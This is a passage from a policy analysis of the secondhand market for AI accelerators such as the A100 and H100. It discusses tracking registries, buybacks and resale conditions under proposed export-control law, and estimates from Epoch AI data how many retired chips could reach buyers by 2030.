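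The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, supported adding the Senate's chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and the final text could come within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act is therefore likely to pass soon, but it was not yet law on December 4.

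The act would have a limited effect on used chips. According to the text from the House Select Committee on China, the act as introduced covers chips in the 3A090 class, which includes the A100 but not the V100. It would not cover sales within the United States. When an A100 is resold abroad, the Commerce Department would probably have to rely on inspections or company statements, because the act requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

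### Buyback and resale conditions

Manufacturers could also buy back old chips and either rent them out or recycle them. This would take the chips off the market without having to track later owners. Some supercomputer suppliers already take back their machines, and Nvidia could offer a discount on new chips in return for old ones.

Buying back retired chips needn't cost very much. The 44,928 V100s from Summit and Sierra, if they still exist, would cost $2.7 million at $60 each. The 9,600 A100s on eBay would cost $24 million at ServerNews' estimate of $2,500 per chip. But a large buyer would push prices up, and an operator making good money renting out its A100s would want more than the current resale price. Nvidia could also use a buyback program to remove cheap competition for its new chips, so a government that supported one should probably insist that working chips stay available for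 supervised use.

Attaching conditions to resale is a cheaper option. A hyperscaler could sell its accelerators only to ITAD firms that agree to identify the next buyer, record serial numbers and put the same terms in their own sales contracts. Microsoft already limits its auctions to approved ITAD firms, so it would not have to start from scratch. These terms would cover a large share of future sales if a few of the largest owners adopted them.

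These conditions become harder to enforce with each resale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company can't use its patents to control a product after selling it, though it can still enforce a contract with its own customer. A hyperscaler could sue an ITAD firm that broke its contract, but would generally have no claim against a later buyer who never agreed to the terms. A law requiring registration would bind those buyers directly.

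The table compares how well the proposals would work for chips that owners already have.

| Proposal | What the chip needs | V100 and A100 | H100 | Could it begin at decommissioning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer registry | Serial number | Works | Works | Yes |
| Inspections to confirm possession | Serial number, ideally a secret key | Work, but relabeling is a risk | Work | Yes, with a registry |
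| Inspections of past training | Firmware that saves snapshots | Do not work | Would need new firmware | No |
| Location verification | Secret key and internet connection | Unreliable | Works in a demonstration | Yes, for H100s |
| Buyback | Nothing | Works | Works | Yes |
| Resale conditions | Nothing, though serial numbers help | Work for the first few sales | Work for the first few sales | Yes |

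For A100s, the most practical combination is a registry that begins at decommissioning, with resale conditions as a stopgap until a law exists.

### Objections to tracking

A registry would burden small dealers more than large ones. Scanning a chip takes seconds, but learning the rules and preparing for audits costs about the same whether a dealer sells 20 chips a year or 20,000. If compliance cost $5,000 a year plus $5 per chip, the small dealer would pay $255 per chip, about 4 percent of the price of a used 80 GB A100, while the large one would pay $5.25. A free official website that checked buyers and issued receipts could remove much of the fixed cost. Exempting small dealers would be a mistake, because buyers who wanted to avoid the registry would go to them.

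A list of who owns powerful computers could also be abused. Sastry and colleagues asked how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a chip registry, and whether it could exempt small users. Thieves could also use the list to find a dozen chips worth $20,000 each, and competitors could use it to learn how much capacity a company has. The registry could record only serial numbers and owners' names, not what the chips are used for, and require officials to give a reason before viewing individual records. It could also leave out anyone with fewer than, say, eight A100s, though dealers would still have to report sales to these buyers so that the registry could add up their purchases. These limits would reduce the danger, but a government could later remove them.

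If selling a chip brings legal risk, some operators may prefer to shred it. The cost of compliance alone is unlikely to have this effect on A100s. SiliconX's sample report values the materials in a scrapped GPU at about $170, so shredding an 80 GB A100 worth $5,800 would waste more than $5,600. Compliance costs could more easily lead operators to shred V100s, which are worth $60 each, and this is another reason to leave V100s out. The bigger risk is that a hyperscaler would shred its old chips to avoid news stories linking them to a dangerous AI system. The law could reassure it by ending its liability once a verified buyer had accepted the chip.

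Researchers have the most to lose if registration turns into a permit system. Cao and colleagues built their cluster for about $32,000, and a long approval process or a shortage of sellers could have stopped them. Officials can register buyers without refusing any of them, and a university that gives its name to rent A100s could give the same information to buy them. Registration would avoid harming researchers only if it is quick and officials can't quietly turn it into a license.

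Countries outside the registry are harder to deal with because a dealer there could buy registered A100s legally and sell them to anyone. US law would still forbid many of those sales, but the government would first have to discover them, and the high prices buyers in China pay for banned chips make the risk worthwhile for smugglers. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports without losing track of the chips. That may be true of H100s and newer chips, but an A100's location can't be verified this way.

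A registry could at least require the serial number and the foreign buyer's name for every A100 that leaves the country. If chips sold to one country kept turning up in China, the government could start requiring licenses for exports to that country, as it did for Malaysia and four others in November. For A100s that are already abroad with unknown owners, the government would have to depend on tips, voluntary registration or offers to buy them back.

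## How many accelerators could reach the used market, and when

A registry or buyback program would have to handle however many accelerators owners sell. Nobody publishes that number, but sales of new chips allow a rough estimate:

used supply in a year = sum over purchase years of (units bought × share retired that year × share still working × share sold outside)

The number of units bought is fairly well known. The share sold outside the company is largely guesswork.

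### How many chips Nvidia has sold

The best public source on purchases is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the hardware and models behind AI. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter and works out how much came from each model:

units = revenue from AI hardware × the model's share of it ÷ average price

Prices are a major source of uncertainty. Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100. It has better information on the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million of them, an average of $25,000 each.

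The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The ranges in the last row are the sums of Epoch's quarterly 5th and 95th percentiles, so they are too wide if the errors in different quarters are unrelated.

| Year of purchase | A100 | H100 and H200 | Blackwell (B200 and B300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from January 31 | 702,000 | 39,000 | 0 |
| 2023 | 193,000 | 889,000 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2,672,000 | 201,000 |
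| 2025, to October 26 | 0 | 707,000 | 2,337,000 |
| Total | 896,000 | 4,307,000 | 2,538,000 |
| Range | 688,000 to 1,164,000 | 3,641,000 to 5,090,000 | 2,166,000 to 2,973,000 |

Huang's count through October 2025 was 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells. By that count, Epoch AI's Hopper total is slightly high and its Blackwell total is about 15 percent low, but both are close enough for estimating used supply.

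The Nvidia series starts in 2022, so it omits nearly all V100s and the A100s sold in 2020 and 2021. An older Epoch AI estimate covers them, but only as total computing speed. The V100's generation totaled about 110,000 H100-equivalents at its peak, and the A100's generation had reached about 220,000 by the end of 2021. Both figures are probably too high, because the older method gives more than twice as many A100s for 2022 as the newer one. The missing chips would add many cheap V100s to the used market but not much computing capacity.

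The table also leaves out about 1.7 million A800s, H800s and H20s, which Nvidia made for China and which will mostly retire there. Some of the A100s are in China too, because Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20 percent of them before the US restricted exports in 2022, according to Epoch AI.

### How many of them owners might sell

The estimate below assumes that 90 percent of chips still work when their owners retire them. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, 92 percent would survive eight years, and a few of those would fail pre-sale tests or break in transit.

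The share sold outside depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia's computing capacity, based on Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. CoreWeave probably comes next, with about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to smaller neoclouds, some of them in projects that governments outside the US promote. The share sold is then

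share sold = 0.6 × hyperscalers' share + 0.4 × other owners' share

In 2025, Google sold about a third as many components as it harvested. That figure covers every kind of part, but it is the best clue available for hyperscalers. No comparable figure exists for other owners, so the central case assumes that they sell half. Weighting hyperscalers at 60 percent and other owners at 40 percent gives an overall share sold of 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 × ½ = 40 percent.

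The true share could be far from that. It would be 10 percent if hyperscalers sold nothing and other owners sold a quarter, or 80 percent if everyone sold at that rate, which is close to the proportion of all equipment for which HPE says it finds a new use.

One company's resale policy can noticeably change the estimate. Analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If Microsoft sold all its retired accelerators, the central estimate of the share resold would rise from 40 to 54 percent, and if it sold none, the estimate would fall to 33 percent.

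### Retirement after four, six or eight years

In the central case, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent of the chips bought in a given year eventually reach the used market. For the A100s bought in 2022, that is

702,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 253,000

To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents using their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An A100 counts as 0.32 and a B200 or B300 as 2.53. The next table gives the rounded central result for each year's purchases.

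| Year of purchase | Used A100s | Used H100s and H200s | Used Blackwells | Total units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 253,000 | 14,000 | 0 | 267,000 | 94,000 |
| 2023 | 70,000 | 320,000 | 0 | 390,000 | 342,000 |
| 2024 | 0 | 962,000 | 72,000 | 1,034,000 | 1,145,000 |
| 2025, to October 26 | 0 | 254,000 | 841,000 | 1,096,000 | 2,380,000 |

The retirement age then determines when these chips reach the used market. Each cell in the table below shows units, with H100-equivalents in parentheses. For simplicity, the table has all chips bought in one year retiring together. Owners would actually spread their sales over several years, so the true peaks would be lower and wider.

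| Year of sale | Retired after four years | Retired after six years | Retired after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 267,000 (94,000) | Chips bought before 2022 | Chips bought before 2022 |
| 2027 | 390,000 (342,000) | Chips bought before 2022 | Chips bought before 2022 |
| 2028 | 1,034,000 (1,145,000) | 267,000 (94,000) | Chips bought before 2022 |
| 2029 | 1,096,000 (2,380,000) | 390,000 (342,000) | Chips bought before 2022 |
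| 2030 | about 3 million (7.6 million) | 1,034,000 (1,145,000) | 267,000 (94,000) |
| 2031 | Chips not yet bought | 1,096,000 (2,380,000) | 390,000 (342,000) |
| 2032 | Chips not yet bought | about 3 million (7.6 million) | 1,034,000 (1,145,000) |

The 3 million units are a rough projection for chips bought in 2026. If Nvidia kept selling at its October rate for the rest of 2025, it sold about 8.4 million H100-equivalents that year, excluding the Chinese versions. New computing capacity from all makers has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia's sales grow at that rate, it will sell about 21 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 36 percent of that is 7.6 million. Converting that to 3 million units assumes that nearly all of these chips are Blackwells, which is reasonable because Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July.

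The 2025 purchase figures are too low because they stop in October. Including the last nine weeks at the same rate would raise the total from 2.4 million to about 3 million H100-equivalents.

The supply of used accelerators grows quickly whichever retirement age is right, because chips bought in 2024 bring about twelve times as much used capacity to the market as those bought in 2022. If owners keep their chips for two more years, this growth will only come later.

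### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows how much capacity reaches the used market by the end of 2030 when one assumption changes at a time. It counts only chips that Nvidia sold by October 2025. Under the central assumptions, which include retirement after six years, 1.6 million H100-equivalents reach the used market.

| Assumption | Value giving less supply | Result | Value giving more supply | Result |
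|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement age | 8 years | 0.09 million | 4 years | 4.0 million |
| Share sold outside | 10 percent | 0.4 million | 80 percent | 3.2 million |
| Units bought | 5th percentile | 1.3 million | 95th percentile | 1.9 million |
| Share still working | 80 percent | 1.4 million | 97 percent | 1.7 million |

The age at which owners retire their chips has the largest effect on how much supply arrives by a given date. It barely affects how many chips they eventually sell, because only a few more break if owners wait longer. That total depends most on the share of chips that owners sell to outside buyers. If the share were 10 percent, the chips in Epoch AI's table would bring 1 million H100-equivalents to the used market over time, and at 80 percent they would bring 7.9 million.

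The share sold is also harder to estimate than how long chips stay in service. Outsiders can get some idea of service life from rental prices and cloud providers' contracts. To narrow the range for the share sold, they would need large owners such as Microsoft and Google to report accelerators separately from other parts.

### How large these numbers are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts worldwide sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 9,600 A100s in the big eBay listing equal about 3,000 H100s, or 0.02 percent of that total. In the central case, the number of A100s bought in 2022 would be about 26 times the number in that listing.

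Used chips will probably remain a small part of the world's computing capacity because the total grows so fast. Epoch AI worked out a simple upper limit. If every chip stays with its first owner for three years, today's used chips can't exceed the entire stock of three years ago. With capacity growing 2.3 times a year, that stock is at most

1 ÷ 2.3³ ≈ 1/12

of today's total. A later estimate from Epoch AI put growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, which would lower the limit to about 1/36.

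One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 24 A100s with 80 GB each, or 48 with 40 GB. The 253,000 used A100s in the central case could hold about 5,300 to 10,500 copies, depending on the mix of the two sizes. Even if owners sold only 10 percent of all their A100s, the resulting 63,000 could hold at least 1,300 copies. That is far more than a government could find by chance, though most would have ordinary owners.

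H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so they are a better guide to capacity for training models than for running them. The number of units matters more for running models, since an 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100.

Smuggling has probably moved more capacity out of official view than resale has so far. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. If chips are retired after six years, the used market would not supply that much worldwide until 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Most retired chips will therefore first go on sale there, where dealers can sell them to a domestic buyer without a license.

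### Will owners retire chips after three years?

Cao and colleagues expect large numbers of used GPUs much earlier. They write that owners plan to phase out many data center GPUs about three years after shipment, around when the warranties end, and that each cycle brings millions of used ones to the market. They start from Nvidia's 2023 shipments of more than 3 million data center GPUs.

Epoch AI counts only about 1.3 million A100s, H100s and their Chinese versions for 2023. The larger figure probably includes smaller cards, which Epoch AI leaves out. "Millions" may therefore be right for all data center GPUs bought that year, but it is too high for the ones that matter most for resale.

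The three-year life also doesn't match the 2026 used market well. If it were right, about 1.1 million A100s and H100s bought in 2023, excluding the Chinese versions, would have been retired this year. At the central resale share, 390,000 of them would have gone on sale. That much supply should have lowered prices, but used H100 prices seem to have risen during the year.

Cao and colleagues have evidence that some owners sell early. Their eBay prices begin three to four years after each chip's launch, when they say large operators start to phase it out. But a few early sellers are enough to create a market price, so the first sales of a model are a poor guide to when most owners retire it. Azure, for example, didn't schedule the end of its V100 rentals until more than seven years after launch.

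### Can buyers absorb the supply?

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's CITP, argued in December 2025 that the used market could not take so many chips at good prices. Nvidia had cited that market to defend the long useful lives its customers assign to chips in their accounts, saying that new buyers would keep purchasing old chips for less demanding work.

Kshirsagar gave several reasons to doubt this. Nvidia's data center business had grown past $115 billion a year, but the companies that might buy old chips had not grown with it. Most businesses that use AI rent computing power instead of running their own hardware. Each group of buyers also has to absorb one generation of chips before Nvidia releases the next. He compared the effect to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, which caused used Teslas to lose 25 to 30 percent of their value a year.

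He also pointed out that a buyer of used H100s needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff. Most of the companies that have these will be selling their own old chips, so they are unlikely to want more at the same time.

His evidence from rents now looks weak. He concluded that December 2025 rents, about $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, barely covered running costs. But the A100's rent was more than three times Zeoli's estimate of its running cost, and rents for both chips held up well in 2026.

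The argument about the number of buyers is harder to dismiss because it has not been tested in 2026. Prices may have been high partly because owners were selling so few chips. In the central case, owners would sell 962,000 of the H100s and H200s they bought in 2024. At $20,000 each, buyers would need about $19 billion, a sixth of the annual revenue Kshirsagar cited for Nvidia's data center business. Even the $59.7 million cluster on eBay had no confirmed buyer.

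Prices will probably fall when large numbers of H100s reach the used market, even if demand for computing stays strong. Kshirsagar was concerned that low resale prices would hurt companies' accounts, but for control of AI the concern is that more people could afford the chips. However, owners may keep or scrap their chips if prices are low, which would limit the effect.

### Will demand keep old chips at work?

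The opposite forecast is that owners will sell hardly any chips for years. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no capacity in 2026 because demand for older GPUs remains strong. It assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 GPUs from a year earlier in 2023, but that fleet included many weaker cards, so those retirements are weak evidence of how soon A100s or H100s will be retired.

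Most of the evidence from 2026 supports this view. For example, CoreWeave's contract into 2029 would keep an A100 bought in 2022 in service for about seven years. The main evidence against this view is the eBay listing, which suggests that someone retired 9,600 A100s, probably after four to six years. But those were the 40 GB version, which is less useful for large models, and their owner may have needed the power for newer chips.

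Six years is therefore a better guess than four for most accelerators, and eight is plausible for many A100s. On that basis, the used market stays fairly small until 2028 and grows sharply around 2030, when the H100s bought in 2024 come up for sale. This forecast depends on continued high demand and could change within months.

### What would keep chips off the open market

Custom chips account for a large part of the world's AI capacity but seldom reach outside buyers. Epoch AI attributes just over 60 percent of world capacity to Nvidia, with most of the rest designed by Google and Amazon for their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. That is more capacity than would be released in all of 2030 in the central case with retirement after six years.

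Google's TPUs may one day reach the used market too. Epoch AI notes that outside customers such as Anthropic are starting to buy them, and those customers could later resell them. A second owner would still need Google's software and a machine built for the chip.

Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. The five hyperscalers held 71 percent of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies have the most in-house uses for old chips and the most reason to worry about bad publicity from a sale. If they reuse or destroy more of their chips than other owners do, a smaller share of each later generation will reach the open market.

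Resale of Blackwells depends as much on the form of the machine as on the owner's policy. Epoch AI finds that most are in liquid-cooled racks of 72. One rack has the capacity of about 180 H100s and cost roughly $3 million new, so few small buyers could use it even at a large discount. Without Blackwells, the used capacity from 2025 purchases falls from 2.4 million H100-equivalents to about 250,000.

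The H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in 2023 and 2024, generally in servers of eight, are therefore the chips most likely to spread widely. In the central case, about 1.3 million of them reach the used market. A program to track used accelerators would gain more from covering these than from covering all the Blackwells, which are easier to notice because buyers need a data center to run them.

Internal reuse may only delay a sale, and owners have little reason to destroy A100s and H100s at current resale prices.

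### What could release chips suddenly

A fall in demand could cause chips bought over many years to retire at once. A100 rents would have to fall a long way before the chips stopped covering their running costs, but every owner would then have to decide within the same few months whether to retire them. If all the A100s, H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's table were retired this way, about 1.9 million chips would go on sale under the central shares, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. That is seven times as many chips as the 2022 purchases would supply in their year of retirement.

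Owners short of cash might also sell a larger share than usual. If they sold 80 percent, the total would be 3.7 million chips. Kshirsagar's point about buyers would apply strongly here, because cloud companies with surplus capacity would not want more. Prices could then fall enough for people with spare power to afford an H100 for the first time. Some owners would probably store their chips and wait for prices to recover.

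Lenders are another possible source of used GPUs. CoreWeave, for example, has borrowed heavily against its GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that its fleet is equivalent to about 852,000 H100s, which is nine times the used capacity from all 2022 purchases in the central case. A forced sale of a tenth of the fleet would put about 52,000 GPUs on the market, more than five times the number in the eBay listing.

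Lenders that took over a defaulted borrower's accelerators would have good reasons to keep them together. The chips earn money only while they run, and a working data center with customers is worth more than a warehouse of loose servers. If xAI defaulted on its loan, for instance, the lenders could rent out its cluster where it stands. Lenders would be more likely to break up a cluster if its lease ended or if rents no longer covered the cost of running it. A company is most likely to default when rents are falling, so forced sales could add to the chips that other owners were already selling.

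Strong demand could also bring chips to the used market early. Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin chips, and an operator that can get enough of them but is short of power may replace its H100s after three or four years. With demand strong, those H100s would sell quickly and at good prices.
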